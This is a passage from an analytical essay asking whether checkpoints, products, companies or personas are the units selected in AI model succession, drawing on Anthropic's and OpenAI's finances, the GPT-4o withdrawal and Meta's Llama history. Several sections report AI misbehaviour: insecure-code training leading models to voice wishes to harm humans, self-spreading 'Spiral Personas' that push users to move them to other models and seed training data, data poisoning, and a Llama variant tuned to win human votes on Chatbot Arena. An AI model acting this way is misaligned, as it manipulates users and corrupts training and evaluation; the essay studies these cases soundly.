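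Laufer and colleagues compared models by the descriptive data attached to them, such as language, licence and task. Models from the same family were more alike than models picked at random, as one would expect if they inherit from a common source. But two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more alike than a fine-tune and its parent. That can happen when fine-tuners make similar changes. For example, two English-only fine-tunes of a multilingual parent are more like each other in language than like the parent. The study did not compare weights or behaviour, which might show a closer resemblance between parent and offspring.

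The drift towards English was strong, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a large market for English-language products. Such a market could cause the drift with or without selection. Suppose there are ten multilingual models and ten English-only ones, and each has two derivatives. If half the derivatives of the multilingual models drop the other languages, English-only models go from 50% of the parents to 75% of the offspring. Both kinds of model had the same number of offspring, so the covariance between fitness and language is zero. The full Price equation has a second term for changes that arise between parent and offspring, and that term accounts for the whole shift. In this example, the market influences what people decide to make, which is closer to design than to selection.

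Nevertheless, an open-weight model can meet Hull's definition more easily than a closed product. People who download it can test it as a whole and build on it if it does well, so the users and the breeders may be the same people. But the download is close to a bare checkpoint, with a name, a licence and some documentation but no interface or price. It counts as a released product, but its success is hard to distinguish from the checkpoint's. The family tree also doesn't show which model IBM itself built next. A model may have hundreds of descendants on Hugging Face even if its developer trains the next one from random weights.

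### A body without a germ line

In most animals, the cells that become eggs or sperm separate early from the rest of the body, and only they can contribute to the next generation. August Weismann, a German biologist, based his theory of heredity on this division between germ line and body in the late nineteenth century. One could object that a closed product is like a body with no germ line. Customers receive answers but never the weights, so they cannot build on the weights, and the copies that serve them leave no descendants. A product would then resemble a sterile worker bee, which feeds the colony but does not reproduce.

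As it stands, the objection would also rule out moths as interactors. A moth's wings leave no offspring either, and neither does any other part of its body outside the germ line, but the moth is still the interactor. The moth and its germ line share a fate, because if a bird eats the moth, its eggs are lost.

A checkpoint need not share its product's fate. A developer can withdraw a failed product but keep training its checkpoint, or sell a product for years and build nothing from its checkpoint. The better objection is therefore that a product's fate may not influence what the developer copies. One could test this by comparing how often developers build on the checkpoints of products that sold well and of products that sold badly. None of the usage studies makes this comparison, because they record only tokens and customers.

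One way users might influence later models is by paying for them. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that a model "reproduces" if it pleases its customers, since they will buy the next one and their payments help to finance it. The idea fits the slow changes in companies' market shares during 2025 better than the Sonnet launches, where the same customers mostly moved from one Anthropic model to the next. The money for a successor also need not come from sales. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites an operating loss at Anthropic of more than $8 billion in 2025, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

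Users' ratings, such as those OpenAI used to train the withdrawn GPT-4o update, can influence the next version more directly. Unlike first prompts on Chatbot Arena, ratings depend on the answers, so the qualities of the model in service can affect how OpenAI trains its successor. But a rating mainly tests the model that wrote the answer. The product's price and name may affect who uses it, and perhaps how generously they judge it, but the checkpoint is a strong candidate for the interactor here too.

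The strongest case for the product as the interactor rests on its name. When users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved to 3.7, the new model started with customers the old one had won. If they trusted it because they had liked an earlier Sonnet, then Claude 3.5's interactions with users helped pass a reputation to its successor, whatever happened to its weights. Fradkin's figures are consistent with this, but also with customers choosing the best programming model they could easily access. To measure how much the name contributes, a developer could release the same checkpoint at the same price under the family name to some users and under an unfamiliar name to others.

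## Is the developer company the unit that wins or loses?

A company spends the revenue from each model across all its models, so one successful product can fund the successor to another. The company may therefore be the cohesive whole whose dealings with the market determine which model lines continue. Economists described firms this way long before companies sold language models.

### Routines and firms

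In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated firms as units of selection and their routines as genes. A routine is something an organised group has learned to do together, such as checking goods before they leave the factory. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) restated the theory in Hull's terms, with routines as replicators and firms as interactors. Profitable firms grow and repeat their routines in new plants, and other firms copy those routines, so a firm's success makes its routines more common.

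A routine is a capacity rather than an activity, so a firm still has its routines when it is closed. No single employee carries a routine, because each person's actions prompt the next person's. Hodgson and Knudsen think this makes routines harder to copy than one person's habits, and that copying a routine usually takes written instructions and a lot of personal contact. At an AI developer, routines would include how staff prepare data, notice that a training run is going wrong and review a candidate model for release.

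Hodgson and Knudsen (2013), in *Darwin's Conjecture Blog*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of their 2010 book, report that Nelson rejects the idea of replicators. They reply that he also calls social evolution Lamarckian, meaning that it passes on characteristics acquired during life, and that this makes sense only if something carries the instructions for those characteristics. Without that requirement, a dog that caught fleas from another dog would count as having inherited them. Other economists object that routines cannot explain a firm's performance unless one also explains what the individuals in it do. That objection has some force for AI developers, because a few researchers may take a method with them to a rival.

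In 2004 Hodgson and Knudsen counted a manager's choice between routines as a form of selection. By 2010 they held that only interactors can be selected, and they called the manager's choice "replicator manipulation". On the later view, a laboratory that simply adopts a new training method has not selected anything. But if staff chose the method by testing a model trained with it, that model can be the interactor, as in OpenAI's trials of training changes.

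### Four conditions

Hodgson and Knudsen set four conditions that every interactor must meet, and leave open whether meeting them is enough. Let *p*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that *i* perishes if *j* does, and let ε be a small number. An interactor *w* must have a set of component replicators such that:

- if *w* perishes, each component almost certainly perishes too, so *p*(component, *w*) is at least 1 − ε;
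- each component is part of *w*'s structure and deals with the outside world through *w*;
- *w* and any replicator or interactor *x* outside the set can survive without each other, so *p*(*x*, *w*) and *p*(*w*, *x*) are both below ε;
- *w*'s properties determine how many successors its components can be expected to have in a given environment.

A company that sells closed models meets the shared-fate condition fairly well. Its models use the same chips and budget, and if it went bankrupt they would probably disappear unless somebody bought the weights. Published weights can outlive their developer. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026 because of what it paid for AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that the margin turned positive after Harvey built its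 own model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights. Harvey could keep developing that line of models even if Kimi's developer closed. Hodgson and Knudsen exclude employees' personal habits from a firm's components because the employees outlive the firm, and the same reasoning excludes open weights and published methods.

Closed models also reach the outside world through the company, which sets their prices and signs the contracts. Its managers sometimes make one decision for all the models. In August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. This delayed successor models regardless of how well the existing ones had sold. Release decisions vary more by model. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the same week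 that its cheaper sibling went on sale.

A developer's independence is harder to establish. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and that they and Microsoft also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. A developer with several suppliers could probably survive losing one, but a developer that depends on a single cloud company is more like a team inside a firm.

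Hodgson and Knudsen use the independence condition to exclude such teams. A team usually dissolves when its firm goes bankrupt, so it cannot survive without the firm. A closed checkpoint would fail for the same reason. But this reasoning works only if we already count the firm as an interactor. If we start by counting the checkpoint as an interactor instead, the company fails the condition, because the checkpoint is not one of the company's routines and would probably perish with it. So the conditions exclude whichever of the two we consider second, and they give no basis for choosing which to consider first. Both can qualify only where their fates are separate, as with a company and a model whose weights it has published.

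Whether the company meets the remaining condition, about successors, is a factual question. Something about the company, beyond the qualities of its individual models, must affect how many later models inherit from it, and money is the most obvious possibility.

### From sales to the next training run

Developers spend customers' payments partly on running the models those customers use and partly on developing new ones. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's figures for 2025 come from an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, treats these figures as reported rather than filed. Anthropic's operating costs in the table are its revenue plus its operating loss.

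| | Revenue, $ billion | Operating costs, $ billion | Costs per dollar of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 1.16 | 3.3 | $2.84 | Company filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.3 | 17.0 | $1.04 | Company filing |
| OpenAI, whole of 2025 | 13.07 | 34 | $2.60 | Press reports of an audited statement |

Customers covered less than two-fifths of OpenAI's costs in 2025, but nearly all of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for that half-year, but this was mostly an accounting charge caused by the rise in its valuation. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in those six months, but that figure includes both training and serving customers, so it does not show how much of the income went into the next model.

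Timing also weakens the connection. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* notes that a developer must book much of its computing capacity years ahead, before it knows what customers will use. By the end of September Anthropic had promised to spend about $900.9 billion, almost all on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, slightly less than those payments alone.

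Anthropic has therefore bought capacity because it expects sales to keep growing. If one model sold badly, the company would still have the chips and could use idle ones to train a replacement. Several poor sellers in a row would be harder to absorb, because the company would still have to pay for the capacity.

### Does investors' money break the link?

Investors can keep a model line going when sales to customers don't bring in enough money. Whether this weakens the connection between a model's sales and its chance of having a successor depends on how investors choose which companies to fund. Suppose each training run costs $5 billion, and company A's product earns $10 billion after running costs while company B's earns $2 billion. A can pay for its next run from those earnings, but B needs another $3 billion.

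| What investors provide | Training runs A can afford | Training runs B can afford |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| $5 billion to each company | 3 | 1 |
| One dollar for every dollar earned | 4 | 0 |
| $10 billion to B alone | 2 | 2 |

Equal funding lets B's line continue even though its product did poorly. Funding that follows sales doubles A's advantage. Sales stop mattering only when investors back the weaker company heavily enough.

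Anthropic looks most like a company whose funding follows its sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year and that it received about $79.4 billion from the sale of its shares in November 2026. At the other extreme, Reflection AI raised more than $2 billion before releasing its first open model, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*, so its investors were judging people and plans. Some investors also have reasons to invest that are unrelated to how well a model sells. Google, Microsoft and several chip companies, including Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it listed, and a developer's spending on training is income for such suppliers even if the resulting model fails.

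Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $131.7 billion. At the rate it bought computing in the first half of the year, that reserve would have lasted more than seven years, though its new commitments are much larger. With a reserve this large, the success or failure of one product need not affect the next training run.

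Still, investors deal with the company as a whole. Nobody can buy shares in Claude Opus but not Claude Sonnet. If one developer raises enough for its next training run and another cannot, the difference lies in the companies' records, staff and prospects, and each company's model lines gain or lose together. This fits Hull's definition better than product sales do, because customers choose one model at a time. Anthropic's founders have kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so most investors can give or refuse money but cannot choose which line receives it.

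When a developer is very small, its fate can be tied to that of a single model. In late 2025 the startup Arcee AI spent much of its remaining cash on one open-weight model, which it pretrained in 33 days. If the run had failed, the company might well have gone under too. Because the company and the model line could have failed together, we cannot tell from this case which of them the environment was acting on.

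A developer may also delay a training run it can afford. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had done this with a powerful new model because of security concerns. On the day its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as safety required and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." thezvi reads the prospectus as less firm, since in his view Anthropic will not slow the general pace of development unless the rest of the industry does too. That reluctance makes sense if companies are interactors, because a developer that waits alone may lose customers, investors and eventually whole model lines to its rivals. If companies are not interactors, it loses much less by waiting. The promise and the prospectus don't show which is true.

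### Too few companies, and too few failures

Hodgson and Knudsen insist that selection needs a population of entities that exist at the same time. Few companies train the most capable models, which makes it hard to separate selection from luck. Suppose there are six, and three of them have some trait, such as a large safety team. If one company drops out, there is an even chance that it lacks the trait, even if the trait doesn't matter. If three drop out, there are 20 possible sets of three, so one time in 20 they would be the three without the trait by chance. That would be the clearest result possible, but an observer who checked 20 traits unrelated to survival should expect to find one that fitted as well.

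Companies also seldom drop out, and most release a successor regardless of how the previous model did. thezvi thinks users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to about $17 billion in the third, growth he considers slow by the company's standards, and it then released Opus 5.5. If every company replaces every model, any selection happens inside companies, as in the two-company example where each firm had four places to fill.

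Hodgson and Knudsen define a firm's fitness as the tendency of its replicators to spread, including to other firms, rather than as its survival. A developer whose training methods all its rivals adopt would therefore be very fit even if no company ever closed. It is hard to show, though, that the company's success caused the copying. The company is a good candidate for the interactor if rivals adopt a method because the company that uses it is making money, but the model is a good candidate if they adopt it because a model trained with it did well on a test. One could compare how widely rivals copy developers with strong models and weak sales and developers with weak models and strong sales, but there may be too few of either to learn much.

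Their rule for recognising selection among groups is that variation within groups must be less than variation between them. In the two-company case where only the company affected success, the trait varied three times as much within companies as between them, but success did not vary among checkpoints from the same company. The rule therefore gives the right answer there only if it refers to variation in success.

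A company that always continues may also be the place where selection happens. Some economists describe the firm as a selection environment for its members' behaviour. Similarly, managers can move chips from one model line to another, as Meta did when it changed lines, without the company winning or losing.

### Developers that stopped

If companies are interactors, a developer's line of models should end because the company did badly, so the clearest evidence should come from developers that gave up training frontier models. The best-known case is Inflection, the startup behind the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and licensed its models. Inflection left the frontier but survived as a smaller business that sold AI to companies, while much of its staff's skill went to a much larger developer.

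Amazon is a more recent but partial case. According to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, which relies on unnamed insiders who spoke to Business Insider, Amazon has stopped developing most of its Nova models and keeps them running only for existing customers. It has also closed a laboratory that it founded in 2024 after acquiring the startup Adept. Resources now go to a research group under Pieter Abbeel, who joined Amazon when it acquired his robotics company, Covariant. The group's new model is due in the autumn. Amazon's spokesperson said that AI models remained one of its most important projects.

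Nothing that happened to Amazon as a company could explain this. One group lost its resources and another gained them, so Amazon was the environment in which they competed. The old line partly continues if the new model takes over Nova's data or training code, but if it takes nothing, Amazon has started a new line. Amazon also owns 14.7% of Anthropic, a stake worth about $159 billion at the price of the November share sale. It would profit from a rival line's success even while dropping its own, so whoever benefits from selection need not be the interactor.

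Hodgson and Knudsen would not count an acquired company as dead. They compare it to Jonah, who lived on inside the whale, and say that a firm perishes only when it loses all its structure, as in bankruptcy. But they also report that teams and routines seldom survive a merger intact. Adept's history fits this pattern, since Amazon closed the laboratory that followed the acquisition, while the man who now runs the new group came from Covariant. In his case and at Inflection, people moved and took their skills with them. Hodgson and Knudsen treat such personal habits as replicators too, but they consider the individual person, not the firm, to be the interactor for those habits.

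## Can a persona be selected apart from the model that carries it?

A persona may be portable between models, since a developer can train new weights towards the character that an older model had. If later models copy the persona, it is a replicator. To be an interactor as well, it must act as a single unit when it deals with users, and those interactions must affect how widely developers copy it.

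### How a model acquires a persona

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a model learns to represent people during pretraining, because it has to predict all kinds of text and can't do that well without representing the people in it. In one of their examples, Linda asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model needs to represent what each of them knows and wants. By the end of pretraining, the model can imitate a wide range of characters, including real people, fictional ones and earlier AI systems.

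Post-training then works on one character, the "Assistant" who answers the user in the training dialogues. Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines a character the model could already play. They cite Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity inside models, the "Assistant Axis", that appears to encode the model's identity as an AI assistant. Pretrained models already have this pattern, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

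A character's traits tend to change together. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, the models also began to express a wish to harm humans. Marks and colleagues argue that because someone who slips flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general. The wider effect goes away if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it on request is not evidence of malice.

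A system prompt can also change the character without changing the weights. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of network activity that control character traits. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples within a conversation can all strengthen or weaken the same patterns.

"Selection" in the name of this theory means that a model settles on one character from its repertoire. No model leaves more descendants as a result, so this isn't selection in Lewontin's sense.

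### How a persona could reach the next model

If engineers continue training the old weights, the persona comes with them. A model pretrained from scratch has to acquire the persona another way, and a written description may be enough. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of such responses.

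Anthropic has a long description of the persona it intends for its Claude models, which it calls a constitution. Marks and colleagues regard the document partly as an attempt to create a new kind of character, which post-training then draws out. The constitution can be a replicator even in the strict sense, since staff can write each version by editing the last.

A persona can also pass to later models less deliberately, through public text. People write about chatbots, developers train new models on that writing, and Marks and colleagues say it appears to influence the personas of current assistants. They also cite Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave better, and that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made it behave worse.

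A persona can persist across model generations without being an interactor. A developer might keep the same written description of a character for five generations because its staff like it, whatever users think. The description would be a successful replicator, but the persona's interactions with users would not have contributed to that success.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of users fighting to keep a particular model is GPT-4o. It was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025, and most users lost access to GPT-4o.

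Protests began within hours. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) reports that one student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It later explained that some of them had needed more time to move their work and had preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth".

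Users who chose the restored GPT-4o did not always get replies from it. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models mid-conversation when the topic was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had picked. The name GPT-4o could therefore stay on the screen while a model with different weights generated the reply.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It gave two reasons: only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and users' feedback about it had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had been brought back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the figure is a share of them or of all users.

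GPT-4o remained available to developers through OpenAI's API. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI also removed the API version that had followed the one in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024, so developers could no longer access the exact weights that ChatGPT was using a year after that.

GPT-5.1 did not last long either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives 11 March 2026 as the day it left ChatGPT. That was less than a month after the removal of GPT-4o, whose admirers had helped to shape GPT-5.1.

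### What the protesters were defending

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers coded all of them by hand. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6% did both. Lai cautions that the people who post are not typical users and may exaggerate grief or anger for an audience.

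Wu, an independent researcher, covered a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts using Wu's codebook. The average account posted about ten times, so the sample leans towards committed campaigners. Of the posts clear enough to code, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two reasons.

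| Reason | Share of posts that gave reasons | What it suggests the user was defending |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | A character |
| Style and quality of the replies | 31% | A character |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% | The freedom to choose, whatever the model |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% | A character or the weights |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% | A wider principle |
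| Personal support and shared history | 11% | A companion built up over time |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, not part of Wu's coding. It suggests that few protesters were defending ChatGPT as a product, which had kept its name and interface throughout, and that many were defending the freedom to choose. In Lai's sample, 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also mentioned rights, compared with 15% of the others.

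It is harder to distinguish the character from the weights. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai interprets such remarks to mean that users saw the character as inseparable from the model, and found few posts about moving a companion elsewhere. But a study by Jaime Banks found that some users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed, tried to recreate their companions on another service.

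But users can't inspect weights. They recognised GPT-4o by the way it wrote, and they often complained when its behaviour changed under the same name. Of Wu's posts, 4,540 were mainly about rerouting, safety settings and similar interventions. The remark about Rui is therefore good evidence that no other model had reproduced the character for that user, but weak evidence that none could.

Rui is also distinct from GPT-4o's persona. A user and a model had developed him together, and other users had companions with other names. OpenAI could try to pass on the general manner these companions shared, but it had no comparable way to pass on Rui, whose character depended on one person's conversations.

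### Did the character survive?

Protesters called the later models "cold", "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of GPT models, tested such claims because no known published study had measured them. It concludes that the models' empathy had not changed. It interprets the protest as grief at losing an attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new models could do less.

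Even if later models showed as much empathy, the character might have changed in other ways that users noticed, such as its humour or its readiness to agree.

OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is better evidence that users' interactions with a persona influenced later models. The company says it improved the models' personality, let users choose styles such as "Friendly", and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. On this account, users liked GPT-4o's manner and objected to losing it, so staff made the next models warmer.

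Evidence of copying is missing. If a baker hears that customers miss an old loaf and invents a softer one, the old loaf has influenced the new recipe, but the baker has copied nothing from it. If OpenAI used GPT-4o's replies as examples when it trained GPT-5.1, some of the old persona passed directly to the new model. If staff worked from the complaints alone, they designed a similar trait from scratch. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which of these it did.

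### Two characters on two sets of weights

We can't use the August protest to separate the effect of the character from that of the weights, because OpenAI replaced both on the same day. Separating them would require testing each character with each set of weights. Suppose a developer has an old model and a new one and can give either model a warm or a brisk character. It assigns users at random to the four combinations and counts how many in each group are still users after a month. The table shows three results it might get.

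| | Old weights, warm | Old weights, brisk | New weights, warm | New weights, brisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the character matters | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Only the weights matter | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Only the original combination works | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

A developer that replaces the old warm model with the new brisk one moves users from the first column to the last. The share who stay falls from 60% to 40% in every row, so only the two middle columns can help identify the cause.

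The new, warm column is roughly what OpenAI attempted with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Wu's count of posts peaked around the retirement in February 2026, when those models were already available, so the people still protesting evidently did not regard them as substitutes. That fits the second and third rows. However, users satisfied with the warmer models had less reason to post, and OpenAI may not have reproduced the character well. ChatGPT's style settings offer several characters on the same weights, so data on how long users of each style stay would help fill the other columns, provided OpenAI assigned the styles at random.

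*Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) applies the crossed design to text, using an older persona. Sydney was the codename of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its system prompt leaked. The study gave 12 models three different system prompts: an empty one, the original Sydney prompt, and the single sentence "You are Sydney". Each model then wrote fairy tales with a hidden message about relationships between AIs, between humans, or between the two. Six topics and 21 combinations of animals brought the total to 4,536 texts.

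The single-sentence prompt is the most useful of the three because it does not describe Sydney. A model that responds to it with a recognisable Sydney must have learned the character in training, probably from what people had written about the chatbot. One could also compare the differences between prompts on one model with the differences between models under one prompt. If the Sydney stories resembled one another across all 12 models more than the ordinary stories did, that would be evidence that a character can pass between lines of models through text. It would be evidence only of copying, since no user chose among the stories and no developer used them to make a decision.

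Selection can act on prompts separately from weights, as it did in the market that Pilgrim and colleagues built. But those prompts were arithmetic instructions, not characters that anyone might become attached to.

### Personas that spread through their users

Some characters seem to spread with no help from a developer. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read at least hundreds of Reddit accounts by hand and found a recurring pattern in which a user reports that an AI, usually GPT-4o, has "awakened", then begins to post on its behalf about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Lopez calls these characters "Spiral Personas". She found almost none before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, which she attributes mainly to an update to GPT-4o on 27 March.

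The users also post text that helps others produce such characters. Lopez distinguishes "seeds", short prompts that call up such a character in someone else's chatbot, from "spores", longer records that define a particular character so that it can continue elsewhere. Users moved their characters to other companies' models fairly often, sometimes at the AI's suggestion. Lopez therefore thinks the character is the agent here and the model is mostly a substrate.

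In Hull's terms, the seed is a good candidate for the replicator, because people copy its text from post to post. The character it evokes is a candidate for the interactor, because the seed's spread depends on whether the character persuades a user to publish it or bores them. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to Lopez's cases, similarly identifies the replicator as a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and describes the persona as "more like a symptom". A persona could then be sincerely friendly while the pattern behind it spread in ways that harmed people.

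Lopez's evidence for copying is thin. She gives no count of confirmed cases and no comparison group, so we can't tell how common the pattern is or what share of seeds spread. She tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of character, but she reports no matching trial on GPT-4o. She also thinks most of the major themes arose independently, because some users were upset to find that strangers had apparently stolen their insights. Themes that arise afresh from the same weights are not replicators, because they are not copied from one another. Lopez leaves open how much of the vocabulary spread by copying and how much models converged on independently.

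The phenomenon also declined noticeably in August 2025, and Lopez says this was probably because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. If the seeds had worked equally well on every model, losing one should have mattered less. Either GPT-4o's weights or its own persona contributed a great deal, but the withdrawal again removed both, so it can't show which.

A commenter on Lopez's post objected that the parasite comparison ignores the beliefs of users, who may think they are helping a sentient being in trouble, much as Christians spread the Bible because they believe it. That is a fair complaint about the word "parasite", but the character still matters to the explanation. The user's belief is part of the environment, like the preferences of the collector who kills pale moths, and the character's claims about itself may produce that belief. The commenter is right that nobody can predict which seeds will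 spread without knowing why people pass them on.

The later *Persona Parasitology* offers partial tests. It predicted that, if selection is strong, distinct strains should appear within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid public posting. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection. It also predicted that decorative features, such as spirals and alchemical symbols, would change more than useful ones, such as a wish for continuity.

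*Mind Viruses* (2026) examined ideas that spread among AI agents. The affected agents often mentioned resonance, persistence, the model as a carrier and some inevitable convergence, themes that seemed mostly unrelated to the idea being spread. Some of this resembles what Lopez found, which may mean that such language helps text spread, or only that models readily produce it. Because the study looked at a system of AI agents, it bears less on Lopez's claim that personas recruit people.

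Even strong evidence that a persona spreads among users would not show that it affects model succession. A seed can pass through thousands of conversations while every developer builds its next model as planned. It affects a line of models only if its text enters the training data, which Lopez says is an explicit aim of many of the manifestos these users post. *Persona Parasitology* predicts that this will happen often even if nobody intends it, and cites data-poisoning findings that the number of harmful documents needed does not grow with the size of the dataset. To test for this, a developer could train two small models on the same data, except with the Spiral texts left out of one, and see whether only the other produced such characters unprompted.

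### Is a persona only a trait?

One can object that a persona is a trait of a checkpoint, as wing colour is a trait of a moth, and not the interactor itself. It is a pattern in the network's activity, and users encounter it only through a model that produces it.

Marks and colleagues found some evidence that a model's preferences extend beyond the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads would lead to a harmless task that the model tends to prefer, and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, it usually favoured the outcome it preferred, while the pretrained model it came from typically stayed near even odds. The preference therefore looks more like a property of the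 whole trained network.

Marks and colleagues also describe several views of where goal-directed behaviour comes from. On one, the model is a neutral simulator and all such behaviour belongs to the character. On another, the model has aims of its own and plays the character like an actor. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism chooses which character to present. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might try one character after another until the user responds, although no single character has that aim. The characters would then change within a conversation, and the model would be what succeeded or failed with the user. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right.

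Hull's definition doesn't require an interactor to have goals, so settling whether a persona has goals would not settle whether it is an interactor. Cohesion is more relevant, and a persona is more cohesive than a moth's colour. The insecure-code experiments suggest that a persona's traits affect one another, since training that targets one changes others. But ChatGPT's separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm suggest that a developer can change some traits and keep the rest.

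For an ordinary release, the objection seems right. The checkpoint and its persona arrive and leave together, and the persona is better described as the part of the checkpoint's behaviour that users respond to. The objection is weaker when one character runs on several models and does well or badly on all of them because of its traits. Spores and seeds may come close to this. A written character shared by several generations of a large developer's models could too, but only if the company keeps or rewrites it because of how users responded to it. The nearest case is GPT-5.1 as OpenAI describes it, and warmth is the trait OpenAI names.

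## What does one complete succession show about where success is decided?

In most successions the checkpoint, the product and the company do well or badly together, so it is hard to tell which one's success mattered. They are easier to separate in Meta's recent history. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Meta replaced its Llama models with a new line called Muse, but its assistant, Meta AI, kept its name and its place in the company's apps.

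### Llama 4 and its missing flagship

On 5 April 2025 Meta published the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives Maverick a score of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, but Meta obtained it with an "experimental chat version" that people could not download. The site's operators said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to human voters. They added the published version to the site, and a week after the launch it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which cautioned that the differences in score were often marginal. VentureBeat reported complaints from users, including one who found Llama 4 worse at programming than a DeepSeek model, and said that Meta blamed bugs.

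Meta had also announced a third model, Llama 4 Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still training. Meta first postponed its release to June. By May it expected to release the model in the "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve it substantially, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Nusca (2025). In July the *New York Times* reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor results in internal tests. BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness* says that testing reportedly stopped when Meta opened a new laboratory, whose senior staff were discussing a closed model instead. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would have had to approve that change. A spokesperson said Meta's position on open source was "unchanged" and that the company had never released everything it developed.

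Behemoth still influenced the models that Meta did release. Meta trained Maverick by codistillation with Behemoth. In codistillation, a model learns from both the text and the probabilities that a larger model, still in training, gives to the possible next words. Meta says this improved Maverick substantially.

Behemoth therefore has a fitness of at least one if we count models that learned from it, and apparently zero if we count models that inherited its weights. But its success as a teacher is poor evidence of selection, because Meta gave it that job before it had finished training. Its poor test results came too late to affect Maverick, just as a bird that eats a moth after the moth has laid its eggs doesn't change the number of eggs.

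### A new laboratory

Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work in the summer of 2025. He put Alexandr Wang in charge of the new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Wang joined as part of Meta's investment of about $15 billion in his data-labelling company, Scale AI, according to Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg’s superintelligence team*. Fortune (2026) reports that the team was rebuilt from the ground up and that staff felt whiplashed.

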